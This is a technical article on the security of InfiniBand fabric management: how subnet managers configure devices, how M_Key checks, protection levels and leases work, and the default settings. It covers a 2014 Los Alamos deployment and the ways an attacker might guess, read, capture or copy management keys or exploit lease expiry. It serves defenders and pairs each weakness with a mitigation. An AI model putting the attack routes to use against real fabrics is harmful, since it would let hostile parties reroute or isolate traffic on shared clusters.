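# Management-plane security of InfiniBand fabrics and subnet managers

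## How an InfiniBand network is configured, and whom it trusts

InfiniBand is a high-speed network that joins many servers closely enough for them to work as one computer. Supercomputers use it, as do some of the clusters on which companies train AI models. The standard comes from the InfiniBand Trade Association (IBTA), a consortium that computer makers formed in August 1999. They wanted to replace the buses that connected a server's processor to its disks and network cards, because those buses could no longer keep up with processors, as Pfister explains in *An Introduction to the InfiniBand Architecture*, but InfiniBand's lasting use has been connecting servers to each other.

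A new InfiniBand switch cannot forward data until a program called the subnet manager (SM) gives it an address and routes. The SM sends these instructions over the same cables that later carry the data. The instructions, and the programs and firmware that handle them, make up the network's management plane. Anyone who can send instructions that the devices accept can change the network's addresses, reroute its traffic or change which users are isolated from each other. The network's security therefore depends heavily on how switches and network cards distinguish the real SM's commands from anyone else's.

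InfiniBand was once the usual choice for AI training and is now the minority one. Dell'Oro Group, a market research firm, put its share of the networks that join AI processors at over 80% in late 2023, according to ISE Magazine's *Ethernet is Winning the War Against InfiniBand in AI Back-End Networks* (2025). Communications Today's *AI network ethernet switch sales more than double in Q1 2026* reports that Ethernet had about two-thirds of switch sales in AI clusters by that quarter, although InfiniBand sales more than tripled with the arrival of NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra processors. Ethernet widened its lead in the second quarter, according to Lightwave's *Ethernet broadens its lead in AI back-end networks*. These figures count switches, not clusters, so it is harder to tell which companies use which network. Dell'Oro attributes the demand for Ethernet to Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle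 and xAI, among others, in insideHPC's *AI Back-End Networks Continue Shift to Ethernet* (2025), but these companies may also buy InfiniBand. Oracle, for example, built its first large AI clusters on Ethernet and then added InfiniBand for the ones with NVIDIA's GB200 processors. Plenty of supercomputing laboratories may still prefer InfiniBand, according to Morgan's *As Goes AI Compute, So Goes Ethernet Networking* (2026).

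### Adapters, switches and addresses

A server joins the network through a host channel adapter (HCA), the InfiniBand counterpart of an Ethernet card, which has one or more ports. Cables connect those ports to switches, and switches to one another. The adapters, switches and cables under one SM form a subnet, which can hold tens of thousands of devices, according to IBTA's *InfiniBand Architecture Specification* page. Routers can join several subnets. The whole network is called a fabric.

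Devices have two sorts of identifier. The GUID is a 64-bit number that the manufacturer gives to a device or port. The SM uses it to recognise equipment, although Oracle found that an administrator on a server can change it. The LID is a 16-bit local address that the SM assigns. Each switch has a single LID, and in the simplest arrangement each adapter port has one too. About 48,000 of the possible values identify single destinations, and most of the rest are used for multicast, where one packet goes to many ports.

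Each data packet carries the LIDs of its source and destination. A switch looks up the destination LID in its forwarding table and sends the packet out of the port listed there. The SM computes all the routes and loads the tables into the switches, which is a large part of why it matters so much to security.

Programs communicate through queue pairs, each made up of a send queue and a receive queue in the adapter. A program places requests on these queues, and the adapter's hardware carries them out. One kind of request is remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which one machine reads or writes another's memory without interrupting the other machine's processor. The memory can be that of a graphics processor, so accelerators in different servers can exchange data with very little delay. Oracle puts the latency at around 500 nanoseconds per switch. To permit this access, a program registers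 a region of memory with its adapter and gives the other program a key for it. These memory keys are separate from the management keys that protect the network's configuration.

The SM is ordinary software. According to SUSE's *Configuring a Subnet Manager* (2026), a guide for Linux administrators, switch manufacturers usually include an SM in the switch's firmware, and administrators can also run one on any server with an InfiniBand port, using the open-source program OpenSM. NVIDIA, which makes InfiniBand hardware, also sells a management product called UFM that includes its own SM. Each switch and adapter contains a subnet management agent, which is firmware that carries out the SM's commands. A subnet can have several SMs for reliability, but only one is the master at a time and the others stand by.

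### Start-up and sweeping

At power-on, the SM can directly reach only its own port. It queries the device at the other end of the cable, which replies with its type, GUID and number of ports. If the device is a switch, the SM sends queries through each of its ports in turn, then through the ports of the switches beyond it, until it has mapped the subnet. The SM relies on the devices' replies for the contents of this map.

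Configuration comes next. Rosenstock (2013), in *Subnet Management (SM) and Subnet Adminstration (SA) in OpenFabrics*, sets out the order in OpenSM, which he maintained at the time:

1. The SM fills the partition tables, which list the groups of ports that each port may communicate with, and sets up any priorities between kinds of traffic.
2. It gives its own port a LID, and then assigns LIDs to everything else.
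3. It loads the forwarding tables of the switches, for single destinations and then for multicast.
4. It moves each link to a state called Armed and from there to Active, at which point data can flow.

If all these settings have taken effect, the subnet is up. If any failed, the SM starts again with a full discovery, which Rosenstock calls a heavy sweep.

After that, the SM runs light sweeps, which only check each switch for port state changes. OpenSM does this every 10 seconds by default, according to Debian's *OPENSM(8)* manual page. A change triggers another heavy sweep. A trap, which is a notice that a device sends to the SM unprompted, can also trigger one, for instance when a link goes up or down. OpenSM tries to keep existing LIDs, since reassigning them on a running network can disrupt traffic.

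As a result, a rebooted server or a replacement card returns to service without a technician configuring it. Unless the operator has given the SM a list of which devices belong where, the SM also assigns an address and routes to any newly connected device that answers correctly, even an unauthorized one.

Once the subnet is up, hosts also need information about it, such as the LID of the machine they want to reach or the packet size the path allows. They get it by querying subnet administration (SA), a service that runs alongside the SM.

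### One management packet, out and back

All this traffic uses a standard 256-byte message, the management datagram (MAD). A datagram that reads or sets a device's basic configuration is a subnet management packet (SMP). For example, the SM might use an SMP to give a LID to an adapter two switches away.

The SM creates an SMP whose header specifies the operation (Set, which writes, rather than Get, which reads) and the record to change, here the port's settings. Code Browser's *ib_smi.h*, a listing of the Linux kernel's definition of the packet, shows few other fields. The new settings take up 64 bytes, and two lists of port numbers, for the outbound and return paths, take up 128 bytes in total. A 64-bit header field holds the management key (M_Key), which a protected device compares with its own copy before acting. The layout has no field for a signature or for the sender's GUID.

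The SM lists port numbers because it can't yet address packets in the usual way. O'Reilly's *Packet Routing During Discovery* explains that the adapter has no LID yet and the switches along the way may have empty forwarding tables. The SM therefore uses directed routing, specifying the port through which the packet should leave at each step. In place of a destination LID, it uses a reserved value, the permissive LID, which any port accepts.

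Say the route is port 1 of the SM's own adapter, then port 7 of the first switch, then port 12 of the second. That makes three hops. The Linux kernel's *smi.c* contains the rules for what happens, which centre on a counter in the header called the hop pointer:

- The packet leaves the SM's adapter through port 1 with the pointer at 1.
- The first switch records the number of the port on which the packet arrived in the list for the way back. It then looks up the next entry in the outward list, raises the pointer to 2 and sends the packet out of port 7.
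- The second switch does the same, raises the pointer to 3 and uses port 12.
- At the target adapter the pointer equals the number of hops, so the packet has arrived and goes to the subnet management agent.

If the port has an M_Key, the agent checks it under rules that depend on the port's protection settings. It then stores the new LID and writes a reply. The reply travels through the recorded ports in reverse order as the pointer counts down, and goes to the SM when the pointer reaches 0. The kernel code discards a packet with more than 63 hops, or one whose route would require an adapter to forward it mid-route. None of these routing rules depends on who composed the packet, so anyone able to put an SMP on the wire can write a route into it. The M_Key check at the destination is what protects the device's settings from that person.

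SMPs start and end at queue pair 0, which each port reserves for them, and travel on virtual lane 15. A virtual lane is one of several separately buffered channels that share a physical cable. Lane 15 carries only SMPs, so congested data traffic does not block the commands that might relieve the congestion. Because the lane has no flow control, a port drops any SMP that arrives when its lane-15 buffer is full. The standard requires a buffer of only one packet, according to O'Reilly's *Detailed Switch Handling of SMPs*. An SM therefore has to expect losses, and OpenSM by default waits 200 milliseconds for an answer, retries three times, and keeps at most four SMPs outstanding.

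Every other management service uses general management packets (GMPs), which behave much more like ordinary traffic:

| | SMP | GMP |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A device's basic configuration | Everything else, such as path queries and performance counters |
| Queue pair of the receiving agent | 0 | 1 |
| Virtual lane | 15 | Any except 15 |
| Routing | By LID or directed | By LID |
| Flow control | No | Yes |
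| Partition check | No | Yes |

The last row matters because InfiniBand uses partitions to keep groups of machines apart, and NVIDIA's security guidelines for InfiniBand state that partitions apply to every packet except SMPs. This exception is hard to avoid, since the SM uses SMPs to set the partitions up. As a result, two customers whose data is kept apart may still be able to reach each other with SMPs, unless something else blocks them. SMPs do not cross routers, as O'Reilly's *Network Layer Overview* notes, so an impostor's SMPs can reach only one subnet.

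An operator can block SMPs at a server without losing much, because servers have no everyday reason to send configuration commands to other machines. But a server needs GMPs to ask the SA for paths, so blocking all of them would stop legitimate work along with the abuse.

### What the design takes for granted

*A Framework for Cyber Vulnerability Assessments of InfiniBand Networks* (Schmitt, 2019), a US Air Force thesis, describes InfiniBand as a data-centre technology whose designers left out defences such as packet encryption because the network is logically separate from the Internet. Oracle, which had to adapt InfiniBand for servers that it rents out, similarly says it was designed for use within a single organisation, perhaps with many users, that trusts its own machines.

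According to NVIDIA's guidelines, InfiniBand's keys take no part in cryptographic operations and serve only as access tokens. The sender puts a number in the packet, and the receiver compares it with the number it has stored and accepts a match as proof of authority. The number crosses the cable in plain text. Unlike a cryptographic signature, it does not depend on who sent the packet or on what else the packet contains. Someone who learned a device's M_Key, by whatever route, could therefore put it in their own commands, and the device could not tell those commands from the SM's.

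NVIDIA presents the central subnet manager (SM) as a security advantage, and it does protect the network from programs that use the standard interface. An application can choose among the partitions that the SM has assigned to its port but cannot add to them. Pfister points out that the standard deliberately offers no function for a host to change its own partition table. The design protects much less against someone who controls the whole server and can send management packets directly, which is Oracle's complaint about it.

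Many Ethernet networks use a standard called 802.1X, which keeps a switch port closed to normal traffic until the connected machine proves its identity, typically to a separate authentication server. In Oracle's Ethernet clusters, a server has no access to the cluster network until it passes this check, and the systems that run the check are outside that network. After the server is admitted, the switches enforce the boundaries between customers.

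InfiniBand has no equivalent step. The SM must exchange packets with an adapter to find out what it is before deciding whether to trust it. The SM is also on the fabric it manages, where servers can send packets to it. NVIDIA's switches have a second connection to a separate administrative network, but the SM's commands to switches and adapters still travel over the fabric. On Ethernet, 802.1X lets the operator start with ports closed, although it controls who may connect and does little to control what they do next.

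### Five positions for an attacker

How much of this an attacker can exploit depends on what they already control. Five starting positions cover the cases that matter for InfiniBand management.

An *ordinary user on a host* has an account or a running job on one server but no administrator rights. This might be a researcher on a shared supercomputer, or somebody with that researcher's password. The user's programs can send data through queue pairs without calling the operating system for each transfer, which makes transfers faster. The operating system and the adapter still control what those programs may open.

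An *administrator on a host* controls one server's operating system, either legitimately or after a break-in. If the adapter's settings allow it, this person can compose SMPs and start another SM. SUSE's guide estimates that setting up OpenSM takes less than 30 minutes and requires basic knowledge of Linux administration. Whether the other devices would accept the new SM's commands depends on keys and priorities that the legitimate operator may not have set.

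A *bare-metal tenant* has the same rights over a server but rents the whole machine from a cloud provider. Any paying customer of a bare-metal cloud might be hostile, whereas a private cluster has a hostile administrator only if something has gone wrong. The provider has no operating system beneath the customer's in which to filter what the adapter sends, but it can lock settings in the adapter's firmware before handing over the server, as Oracle does.

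An *intruder on the manager's machine* has broken into the computer or switch that runs the authorised SM. This is the strongest of the five positions, because commands from this machine carry the correct keys and come from the correct place. The checks in the switches and adapters therefore offer no protection against them. OpenSM also keeps a file in its cache directory that lists, by GUID, the M_Keys it has assigned.

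A *person with physical access*, such as a technician, a visitor or someone who handled the hardware before delivery, can unplug a server, swap two cables or connect their own device. Because the port has no admission step, if a device answers the SM's queries as an adapter should, the SM will normally assign it a LID soon after the next sweep. If the person also has administrator rights on that device, the fabric has gained a host whose administrator the operator has not vetted.

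## The management key: how a device checks a configuration command

Each port keeps its M_Key in a record named PortInfo, next to its LID, its link settings and the LID of its SM. The SM writes the key with the same Set command it uses for the other fields, so anyone who can write to PortInfo can also replace the key. If the stored key is zero, the port accepts every command, so the SM can install the first key without credentials, and so can anyone who reaches the port before the SM does. Each adapter port has its own M_Key, while a switch has one for all its ports.

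### The check, step by step

In most adapters and switches the check runs in firmware that manufacturers do not publish. In one older family of adapters, which passed from PathScale to QLogic and then to Intel, the subnet management agent is part of the Linux driver, so the whole procedure is open to inspection. In the code that Intel (2012) released, an arriving SMP goes through these steps:

1. If a lease timer has run out, the agent clears it and sets the protection level to 0. This happens only when an SMP arrives, and before the agent looks at the key.
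2. The agent compares the key in the packet with the stored one. The request passes if they are equal, if the stored key is zero, or if the calling software has marked the packet as exempt.
3. If the request passes, the agent obeys it. A Get, a Set or a TrapRepress (the SM's acknowledgement of a trap) also stops any lease timer that is running.
4. If the keys differ, the agent still answers a Get at protection levels 0 and 1. A Get at a higher level is a violation, and so is a Set or a TrapRepress at any level.
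5. For a violation, the agent adds one to a 16-bit counter, which stops at 65,535.
6. If the port has a lease period and no timer is running, the agent starts one.
7. The agent sends the SM a trap and drops the request.

When a device drops a request, the sender gets no reply, so an SM with an outdated key cannot distinguish a healthy device that rejected the key from a lost packet or a dead cable. Foraker (2012), in *opensm*, proposed changes to OpenSM, including one that treats an unanswered Get as a possible key error and stops the SM from reporting the subnet as cleanly initialised.

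The trap is more informative. In Intel's driver, it contains the wrong key, the attempted operation and the record the sender tried to reach. If the packet used directed routing, the trap also includes as much of the return path as fits, which could help an operator work out where the packet came from. But the driver sends no trap if the link is inactive or if a minimum interval hasn't passed since its last trap. The interval is 4.096 microseconds times a power of two that the SM chooses.

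Devices may differ in when they send a trap for a wrong key. Shelvapille (2008), in *IBTA Compliance*, asked other developers whether the specification wants a single trap when the timer starts or one for every violation, since the wording seemed ambiguous. Intel's driver tries to send one each time. NVIDIA describes the trap as optional, so the absence of traps doesn't show that nobody has tried a wrong key. When the same sender causes the same violation repeatedly, NVIDIA's SM logs only some of the repeats, at intervals that grow from 1, 2 and 5 to 100, 200 and so on. The counter on the device is therefore a better guide to the number of attempts than the logs.

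### Protection levels

The protection level is a two-bit setting, also in PortInfo. It has no effect on requests that carry the right key. For the rest, it works as follows:

| Level | Get with a wrong key | M_Key shown in the reply | Set with a wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Obeyed | The real key | Dropped |
| 1 | Obeyed | Zero | Dropped |
| 2 | Dropped | No reply | Dropped |
| 3 | Dropped | No reply | Dropped |

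These rules come from the InfiniBand specification, which is available to IBTA members, according to IBTA's *What's new* (2022). NVIDIA's manual for UFM describes levels 0 to 2 in the specification's terms, and Intel's code applies the same rules. Level 3 adds nothing to level 2 in practice, because NVIDIA gives both the same meaning and Intel's driver only tests whether the level is below 2.

Level 0 gives almost no protection against a deliberate attacker. Anyone who can send an SMP can request PortInfo, read the M_Key in the reply and put it in a Set command, which takes two packets. The level still gives some protection against accidents, such as someone mistakenly starting a second SM with a different key, provided that this SM does not read the existing key and adopt it.

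Level 1 hides only the key. Someone without it can still map the network and read each port's partition table, because both need only Get requests. Level 2 prevents this too, but it also affects diagnostic tools that use SMPs. These tools work normally at level 1 but need the key of every device they query at level 2, so an operator has to give the keys to more programs, and perhaps more machines. NVIDIA still recommends level 2.

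Level 2 also makes it harder to restart an SM. If devices have different keys, the SM needs a device's GUID to pick the right key, but it needs the key to read the GUID. Foraker called this a chicken-and-egg problem and proposed that OpenSM save two files between restarts. One lists M_Keys by GUID, and the other records which port is at the far end of each cable, so the SM can look up the likely GUID of a device before contacting it. OpenSM treats both files as hints, since a technician may have moved a cable in the meantime. If it has no entry for a device, it tries the key in its configuration file.

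### The lease: recovery against exposure

If an SM's machine fails and its keys are lost with it, the lease gives a replacement SM a way around the check so that it can configure the devices.

Suppose the devices are at level 2 with a lease of 60 seconds, and a replacement SM starts up with a different key. Its first request to a device fails the check, so the device starts its timer and sends a trap to the old SM, which is no longer there to respond. A minute later the replacement tries again. The timer has run out, so the device lowers its protection level to 0 and answers. Writes still need the M_Key, but the device now includes it in its replies. The replacement reads the key and uses it in a Set command to install its own.

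Foraker warned that OpenSM might have to wait through several leases before it recovered a whole subnet. This is probably because OpenSM discovers the subnet outwards from its own port, so it may have to wait again at each layer of switches.

Only a request with the right key should stop the timer, but an earlier version of the Linux driver also let some wrong-key requests stop it. At level 1, a wrong-key Set correctly started the timer, but a wrong-key Get, which is permitted at that level, then cancelled it. A replacement SM could therefore have kept itself locked out by repeatedly polling a port. Foraker corrected the driver in *IB/qib*, citing two clauses of the specification which establish that a valid key stops the timer and a permitted Get with a bad key does not. He also noted that the bug made the lease useless on a port that recorded itself as the location of the SM, because the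 port's own trap would cancel the timer.

An attacker could follow the same steps as the replacement SM. They would send one request with a wrong key, keep the real SM from responding until the lease ran out, and then read the key. They would need to be able to send SMPs and to crash, isolate or overload the SM for that long. This is an inference from the rules of the check, not a demonstrated attack.

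How hard it would be probably depends on the target. OpenSM's light sweeps contact every switch, by default every 10 seconds, and a sweep request with the right key stops a switch's timer even if the SM never received the trap. Light sweeps do not query adapters, so an adapter depends much more on its trap reaching the SM and on the SM answering. Like other SMPs, traps can get lost. If an adapter sends its trap only once, losing that packet might be enough to expose its key even while the SM is working normally.

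The exposure could also last longer than the gap. When OpenSM sets up a port, it compares the port's protection level with the configured one and rewrites the level if they differ. But this does not change the key, so anyone who read it in the meantime can keep using it until the SM installs a new one.

A lease of zero means the timer never starts, which closes this route. But a replacement SM without the old keys would then have to wait for someone to reboot or re-key the devices by hand, perhaps thousands of them. A very long lease is a compromise. The field allows up to 65,535 seconds, a little over 18 hours, and an operator would very likely notice if the SM were silent for that long.

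NVIDIA recommends a lease of 60 seconds, which makes recovery quick but means an attacker needs to silence the SM for only a minute. A longer lease looks better for an operator who keeps a safe copy of the keys, because a replacement SM with the right keys does not have to wait for the lease to expire. The SM has to contact the device at intervals shorter than the lease, and one of Foraker's patches was meant to ensure that the sweep interval and the lease were set sensibly.

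### One key for the subnet or one for each port

In 2012 OpenSM supported only one M_Key for the whole subnet. A single key is simple to manage because every SM and diagnostic tool uses the same one, but anyone who learns it from one device can configure all of them. This is a serious weakness when some of the devices are in servers the operator does not control. Foraker intended his patches partly as groundwork for separate keys, which he thought OpenSM might assign per host, derive from a common value or generate at random.

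NVIDIA's SM now offers a separate key for each adapter port, router port and switch. An attacker who learns the key of one adapter port can reconfigure that port, but the key does not work on the switch next to it.

The SM does not need a stored list to produce these keys. NVIDIA explains that it applies a hash function, which turns its inputs into a number that looks random, to two values:

M_Key of a port = hash(GUID of the port, seed)

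The seed is the M_Key value in the SM's configuration file. When per-port keys are switched on, the SM uses this value only to calculate the devices' keys and no longer sends it to them. NVIDIA does not name the hash function used in the calculation. GUIDs are not secret, so the protection depends on keeping the seed secret. Someone who had the seed and knew the function could calculate the M_Key of every device on the subnet.

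That makes a predictable seed dangerous. According to an older edition of NVIDIA's manual, an operator who switched on per-port keys without choosing an M_Key got a seed of 1. Each port would have had a different, random-looking key, but anyone who knew the function could have calculated every key. According to the newest edition, the SM generates a random seed in this case. An operator can also request a random seed by setting the seed to its highest value, sixteen hexadecimal Fs.

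#### Changing the keys regularly

NVIDIA's SM can also replace the keys on a schedule. NVIDIA recommends doing so every 24 hours, and the SM treats any interval shorter than 10 minutes as 10 minutes. At each change, the SM uses SHA-512, a standard hash function, to compute new keys from random data supplied by the operating system, the port's GUID and the type of key. An M_Key has only 64 bits, so the SM must shorten the 512-bit result, but NVIDIA does not explain how. The SM then saves the new keys in the file that lists them by GUID.

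With daily changes, a stolen key works for at most a day, and for 12 hours on average if thefts are equally likely at any time. Daily changes do little against an intruder who can return to the file and read the new keys. The SM changes keys only on devices that support dual keys, a feature that presumably lets a device accept both the old and new keys during the changeover. Older equipment on the same network keeps its key indefinitely.

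A diagnostic tool that has loaded the keys stops working when they change. The SM therefore waits one full interval after starting up before it first changes the keys, so that it does not interrupt tools already running.

Random keys also make the saved file more important, because a replacement SM can't recalculate them from the configuration and the GUIDs, as it can with a fixed seed. It needs the file or has to wait for the leases to expire. NVIDIA warns operators to turn per-port keys off before they uninstall UFM. Otherwise, after a fresh installation, the SM and the diagnostic tools may be unable to send management datagrams over the network. In principle, a 60-second lease should allow the new SM to recover the devices, but NVIDIA's warning does not mention this, and it would be unwise to rely on it without testing.

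### Default settings

This protection is off by default. The configuration file that AlmaLinux distributes with OpenSM sets the M_Key to zero, and NVIDIA's *UFM Subnet Manager Default Properties* lists the same value. With a key of zero, every device accepts commands from anyone who can send it an SMP, whatever the protection level.

| Setting | OpenSM default | NVIDIA's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
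| M_Key or seed | 0 (no protection) | Random |
| Protection level | 0 | 2 |
| Lease period | 0 (never expires) | 60 seconds |
| Separate key for each port | Off | On |
| Regular key changes | Off | Every 24 hours |

The last two rows apply only to NVIDIA's version of the SM. The newest UFM manual gives a default lease of 60 seconds, but the lease has no effect while the key is zero.

When an operator enables per-port keys in NVIDIA's SM, the SM also changes most of the other settings if they were left at zero. It generates a random seed, raises the protection level to 2 and sets the lease to 60 seconds. This in effect resolves the dilemma in favour of recovery, because an operator cannot combine per-port keys with a lease that never expires.

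When UFM starts, it may overwrite the M_Key and the per-port setting in the SM's configuration file with values from its own configuration. An operator who edits only the SM's file could therefore believe that the keys are on when UFM has turned them off again. The operator can check by reading PortInfo from a few devices without a key, because at level 2 they should not respond.

### Oracle's readable and secret keys

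Oracle's InfiniBand switches had two kinds of M_Key, readable and secret. A device gives a readable M_Key to anyone who asks for it over the InfiniBand network, as at protection level 0, but gives a secret M_Key only to a sender that already knows it.

Oracle's *Sun Datacenter InfiniBand Switch 36 HTML Document Collection for Firmware Version 2.1* describes the readable key, the simpler of the two, as a 48-bit value that works like a password and must be the same on every SM. An administrator had to stop the SM before changing the key. Once the key was set, a common diagnostic command could no longer enable, disable or reset ports. This would have prevented mistakes with that command, but not an attack by someone who read the key first.

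Secret keys took more work to manage. According to Oracle's *smsubnetprotection Command* (2016), an administrator could list up to 10 keys, with one in current use, and the master SM distributed the list to the other SMs. The SMs encrypted this exchange using a password of eight letters and digits. There are about 2^48 such passwords, far fewer than the 2^64 possible keys.

For each secret key the administrator entered for trusted devices, the system generated another for untrusted ones. This scheme uses more keys than one for the whole subnet, but fewer than one for each port. Anyone who learned an untrusted device's key could presumably reconfigure other untrusted devices, but not trusted ones.

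Oracle's instructions for joining two networks show what the keys do. If both networks have the same secret keys, they merge into one subnet. If their keys differ, they stay separate even when cabled together, because neither SM can discover the other's devices. If only one has secret keys, its SM takes control of the other network. A hostile SM with a key would likewise take control of a network without one, unless something other than the M_Key stopped it.

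Mixing firmware versions could cause a similar split. Firmware 2.0 did not support secret keys, so if the master SM was using them, any SM on that version could no longer detect the fabric. Oracle told customers not to enable secret keys until they had upgraded every SM, and to disable them before any downgrade.

### Los Alamos, 2014

Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory that runs large supercomputers, turned to M_Keys because of a program that was supposed to speed up its jobs. Coulter's (2014) slides from the laboratory, *L M N O P Keys*, describe the case.

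The program, Fabric Collective Accelerator, speeds up operations in which all the processes of a job exchange or combine data. It uses multicast groups, which it manages through requests to the SA. Linux had no interface that let an ordinary user's program manage these groups, so the program had to send the management datagrams itself, through a device file normally reserved for administrators. Linux could not limit users of that file to SA requests, or let them read settings without also letting them write, so the laboratory had to give every user full access to it.

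This gave ordinary users on a host a power that otherwise belongs to its administrator. Coulter's slides list ways they might use it, such as flooding the network with management datagrams, disabling ports (including the SM's own), or starting a rogue SM. The slides do not report that any user did so.

In response, the laboratory set an M_Key at protection level 2, with a lease of 604,800 seconds (one week). This addressed only part of the list. A user without the key could no longer disable a port or reconfigure a device. But the M_Key does not stop floods, because a device must receive a packet before rejecting it, and SA requests are GMPs, which the M_Key does not cover.

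The key on the slides is the number 3. This may be a placeholder, but if it was real, any user could have guessed it within moments. The slides also show it in the configuration file of the diagnostic tools, because the tools needed the key to work at level 2.

When Coulter queried a device, it reported a lease of 14,976 seconds instead of the intended 604,800. The intended value was too large for the lease field, which is 16 bits. Intel's driver reads the lease as a 16-bit number, Foraker's patches show that OpenSM stores it as one, and NVIDIA gives its range as 0 to 65,535. Larger values wrap around, so the device received only the remainder of 604,800 divided by 65,536, which is 14,976.

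The planned one-week lease had become about four hours and ten minutes. This seems to have caused no harm, and four hours is still long compared with NVIDIA's 60 seconds. Other values would have been worse, since the same arithmetic would turn 65,540 seconds into 4 seconds and 65,536 into zero, a lease that never expires. An administrator can catch this kind of error by reading the setting back from a device, as Coulter did.

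The new key also triggered warnings. Under the heading "Unexpected Fallout", Coulter shows part of the SM's log from 14 March, in which three switches reported a wrong M_Key within one second. All three were spine switches, the central switches that connect the others. The log lists the switches that received the bad requests but not the machine that sent them, and the slides give no cause. Three reports so close together, from switches in the same role, suggest that an automatic process was contacting each in turn. The source was more likely a monitoring tool that nobody had given the new key than an intruder, but the log alone is not enough to confirm this.

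## Guessing, reading and stealing management keys

An attacker who lacks the M_Key can try values until a device accepts one, read the key from a device or a cable, or copy it from a file. Guessing a random 64-bit key is infeasible, so the practical risk depends on who can reach the copies on devices, cables and disks.

### Trying every value

No paper, thesis, conference talk or vendor advisory appears to describe anyone finding a random 64-bit M_Key by trial. Johnsen, Holen and Moxnes (2014) come closest in an Oracle patent, *System and method for providing restrictions on the location of peer subnet*. They call a fabric secure as long as nobody has compromised or "guessed" the M_Key and only authorised staff can reach the switches' administrative connections, but they don't describe how the key could be guessed.

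The published discussion of guessing is about memory keys, which typically have 32 bits. *A Double-Edged Sword* (2019), a paper on the security of remote memory access, argues that attackers can guess these keys more easily because many storage systems use only a few large memory regions. The paper leaves the design of a real attack to later work. Schmitt also considered guessing memory keys but found no way to put chosen values into a packet, so did not try it. These discussions are of little use for judging how easily M_Keys can be guessed, because M_Keys have about four billion times as many possible values.

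Each guess at an M_Key costs the attacker one SMP. As an illustration, suppose the attacker can send 582,000 guesses a second. On average, the search succeeds halfway through the 2^64 possible values:

2^63 guesses ÷ 582,000 per second ≈ 1.6 × 10^13 seconds ≈ 500,000 years

The length of the key makes an enormous difference:

| Key length | Average search | Chance of success within one day |
|---|---|---|
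| 32 bits (a memory key, for comparison) | About 1 hour | Certain |
| 48 bits (Oracle's readable M_Key) | Nearly 8 years | About 1 in 5,600 |
| 64 bits (a standard M_Key) | About 500,000 years | About 3 in a billion |

The rate comes from Schmitt's laboratory, where two hosts running ten copies of a test program sent that many echo packets, not SMPs. A real search for an M_Key would probably be slower, since a port drops any SMP that arrives when its lane-15 buffer is full. A 400-gigabit link carrying only 256-byte management datagrams could carry about 195 million a second, ignoring headers. Even at that speed, the average search would take about 1,500 years.

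The reason to change keys is that they can be stolen, since daily changes add little protection against guessing. Each change forces an attacker to start again instead of ruling out values already tried, but this only doubles the average search, from about 500,000 years to a million.

All of this assumes a random key. An attacker counting up from 1 would reach the key in the Los Alamos configuration, 0x3, on the third attempt. Coulter's slides also give the value 3 to the SM_Key and to the key for trusted SA requests, so an attacker who guessed one key would have reason to try the same value for the other two. An attacker could also start with example keys from manuals. NVIDIA's *ibdiagnet InfiniBand Fabric Diagnostic Tool User Manual v2.9.0* uses 0x00ff in a sample command, which counting up from 1 would reach in 255 guesses.

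#### What counters and traps add

Violation counters and traps can reveal guessing, but they do not stop it. The check in Intel's driver has no lockout, so a device handles each wrong key the same way, no matter how many came before it.

The counter is also too small to measure a serious search. It stops at 65,535, which the illustrative attacker would reach in about a ninth of a second, so a full counter could mean 70,000 wrong keys or 50 billion.

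The SM's log also understates the volume, because NVIDIA's SM records only some of the repeats from one sender. A day of guessing at 582,000 a second might leave about 30 lines, even if every guess produced a trap. An operator who waits for many log entries could miss the attack, so an alert should go off after the first few. Even that could be too late if the key is weak, because the person counting up to 3 causes only two violations before succeeding, which look much like those from a diagnostic tool with an outdated key.

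A flood of guesses could also do damage without finding the key. The SM's answers must pass through the same lane-15 buffer that the attacker is filling, so the flood might keep them out until the lease expires. This follows from the design, but nobody appears to have demonstrated it.

### Easier ways to get a key

An attacker has several better options than guessing. Most of them depend on settings that the operator controls.

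| Route | What the attacker needs | Published demonstration | What closes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key left at zero | The ability to send SMPs, usually as administrator of a host or as a bare-metal tenant | Yes, of the effect, in a laboratory | A random M_Key |
| Reading the key at level 0 | The ability to send and receive SMPs | Reading the field is a normal function; no published attack | Protection level 1 or higher, while it lasts |
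| Taking a shared key from one device | Control of a host whose adapter exposes the key | None found | Separate keys, which limit the loss to one port |
| Capturing a key on a cable | Physical access to the link, or control of a switch or adapter on the path | None found for M_Keys | No M_Key setting; separate keys limit the loss |
| Copying key files | Read access to the SM's machine or to a diagnostic tool's copy | None found | File permissions; regular key changes make old copies useless |

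An adapter that blocks its host from sending and receiving SMPs closes the first two routes to that host's administrator, whatever the key settings.

#### Zero keys and readable keys

An attacker doesn't need to steal a management key if it is set to zero. In Schmitt's test network, one host could switch off a port elsewhere with a standard diagnostic tool, as one would expect on a fabric with OpenSM's default settings.

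In this case every request passes the check, so the violation counter stays at zero however many unauthorised commands the device carries out. Coulter's slides show a device in this state, with a key of zero, a lease of zero and no violations. An operator who sees no violations should therefore also confirm that a key is set.

Setting a random key closes the gap only if the SM does so before software on the host sets its own. Johnsen, Brean and Torudbakken (2016) point out in another Oracle patent, *System and method for providing switch based subnet management packet (SMP) traffic*, that such software could install an M_Key on the local adapter first, which would leave the SM unable to manage that port. They consider this tolerable because the SM can ignore a port with an unknown key and leave its link uninitialised, which would cut the host off from ordinary traffic.

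The same trick on a switch could affect many machines, so the design avoids a race to set switch keys. Administrators install those keys through a separate connection instead of over the fabric, and give them a lease that never expires. Host software therefore never finds a switch without a key.

Protection level 0 is hardly better than a zero key against someone who can send SMPs. A device returns to level 0 when its lease expires, so an operator who has chosen level 2 still depends on the SM answering before then.

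#### One key on every device

When all the devices share a key, the attacker needs only the one that protects it worst.

Suppose a subnet has 1,000 hosts, each with a 0.1% chance of leaking its key in a given year. If they all share one key, there is about a 63% chance that at least one host leaks it that year, giving whoever obtains it control of every device. Separate keys don't change the chance of a leak, but they limit the exposure from each leak to one adapter port.

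How easily a key can be stolen from a host depends on the host's adapter. In older adapters whose management agent is part of the Linux driver, the host's administrator could presumably read the key from the driver's memory. The 2014 patent by Johnsen and colleagues describes someone retrieving the M_Key from the local adapter's driver and using it to change the fabric. Oracle relied on secure adapter firmware to keep the key away from host software. The 2016 patent by Johnsen and colleagues describes how this allowed a single key to be used across the fabric. However, it also made the whole fabric depend on that firmware in every adapter.

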